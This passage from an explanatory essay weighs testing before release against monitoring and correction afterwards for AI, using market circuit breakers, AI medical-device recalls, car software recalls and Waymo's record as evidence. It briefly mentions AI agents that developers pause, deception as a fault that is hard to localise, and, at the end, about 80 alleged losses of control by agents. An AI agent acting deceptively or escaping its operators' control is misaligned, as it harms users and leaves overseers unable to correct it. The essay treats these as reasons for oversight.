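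China's experience in January 2016 was worse. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On January 4, the first day of the rule, the market reached both limits. It reached both again on January 7, within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Many economists suspect that investors hurried to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. But Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the rule was probably only part of the cause of the falls.

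An AI developer that pauses its own agents doesn't face quite the same problem, because the pause stops the activity directly. The Chinese case is more relevant to restrictions that people can see coming. If a government announced that it would soon ban downloads of an open-weight model, many people would download it before the ban began. A restriction triggered by a threshold should therefore take effect with little notice, and staff should test how the threshold works when people try to act before the restriction begins.

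### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices offer a more direct test of whether early checks prevent later trouble. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but usually doesn't require a trial on patients. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives an idea of how little is known about whether these devices make patients healthier.

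Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

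The study compared devices at one point in time, so it couldn't establish that validation catches faults early. Careful companies may both validate their devices and build them better. A recall also depends on somebody finding a fault and acting on it, so a faulty device may never be recalled if it has few users or its maker doesn't look for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but wider use of the companies' devices could also explain the difference.

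A later study suggests a smaller effect. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation. Makers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features, such as whether the device included hardware, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. Both estimates were very uncertain.

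Hardware seems to have mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a physical machine, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Ren and colleagues emphasise that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher risk of recall. They estimated this risk at 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

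The most common problems among the recalled devices were with how people used them. This matters for general-purpose AI because people use it in many more ways than a scanner. A trial before release can cover a scanner's intended use fairly well, but it can't cover everything people might ask a chatbot. The early recalls are a good reason to monitor a new system most closely in its first year, but they are weaker evidence for how much testing a developer should do before release.

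### Repairs that reach every car

A recall helps only if the product gets repaired. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has estimated that owners leave about a quarter of recalled vehicles unrepaired. To get the repair, they have to read a letter, book an appointment and do without the car for a while. When the fault is in software, some carmakers can send the repair over the internet, and the owner may not have to do anything.

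If a recall of a million cars has a completion rate of 75%, 250,000 still have the fault, whereas a download that reached 98% of the million would leave 20,000. In the model, downloads therefore allow a much higher r for harm that hasn't happened yet. Real rates vary, and comparing them isn't a fair test of the two methods, since cars that accept downloads tend to be newer and owners of old cars are less likely to respond to recalls. But the main reason for the difference is that a download doesn't require an appointment.

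A completed repair may still not work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US and sent them a software update meant to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, partly because cars that had received the update had later crashed. Drivers had to opt in to part of the change and could easily reverse it.

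A developer can update a hosted AI model directly, much as a carmaker can update cars that accept downloads. An open-weight model is more like an old car whose maker has no list of owners, because its developer may not know who has a copy. In both cases, a high completion rate means that many people have the new version, but further monitoring is needed to establish whether it is safer.

### What Waymo's record can tell AI developers

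Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses almost every method in this debate. It tested its cars with safety drivers, expanded city by city, monitors the cars in service and updates their software. The results look good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

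On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. At the end of the month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which didn't yet have a fix. A company that can update every car it runs may still have to wait until someone works out what the update should contain.

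The freeway pause is a good example of a limited response because it removed the cars from the roads where they had gone wrong and left most of the service running. A developer can limit its response this way only if it knows where the fault occurs, which is easier to identify for a driving fault on freeways than for a fault such as deception.

Waymo's safety figures aren't causal evidence for any one of its methods. Trips weren't randomly assigned to Waymo and human drivers, and the company produced the comparison itself, although 82% is a large gap for remaining differences in roads and conditions to explain. The total also doesn't separate the effect of testing before release from the effect of corrections afterwards.

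The record is also better evidence about ordinary harm than about rare disasters. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause roughly three deaths in 270 million miles. With so few deaths expected, chance could make a somewhat safer system look more dangerous than human drivers, or the reverse. Waymo has driven far enough to show clearly how its injury rate compares with that of human drivers, but not yet its death rate. The record would be almost no help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in ten billion miles.

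Still, driving has an advantage over general-purpose AI because everyone can count miles. Pan and colleagues used Californian test data from December 2017 to November 2019 to study disengagements, occasions when a car left its self-driving mode, usually without a crash. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2% a month. After allowing for monthly variation in the counts, the plausible range ran from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%, so the apparent improvement could have been chance. Without the mileage, they couldn't have calculated a rate.

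AI developers rarely publish how much work their systems do, whether measured in tasks, hours or tool calls. If the 80 or so losses of control alleged in California's complaint came from 10,000 runs, the agents were alarmingly unreliable, but if they came from 10 billion, such failures were very rare. Until developers publish both the number of failures and the amount of use, outsiders can't estimate p for even the common failures, and the choice between prevention and response will depend largely on guesses.
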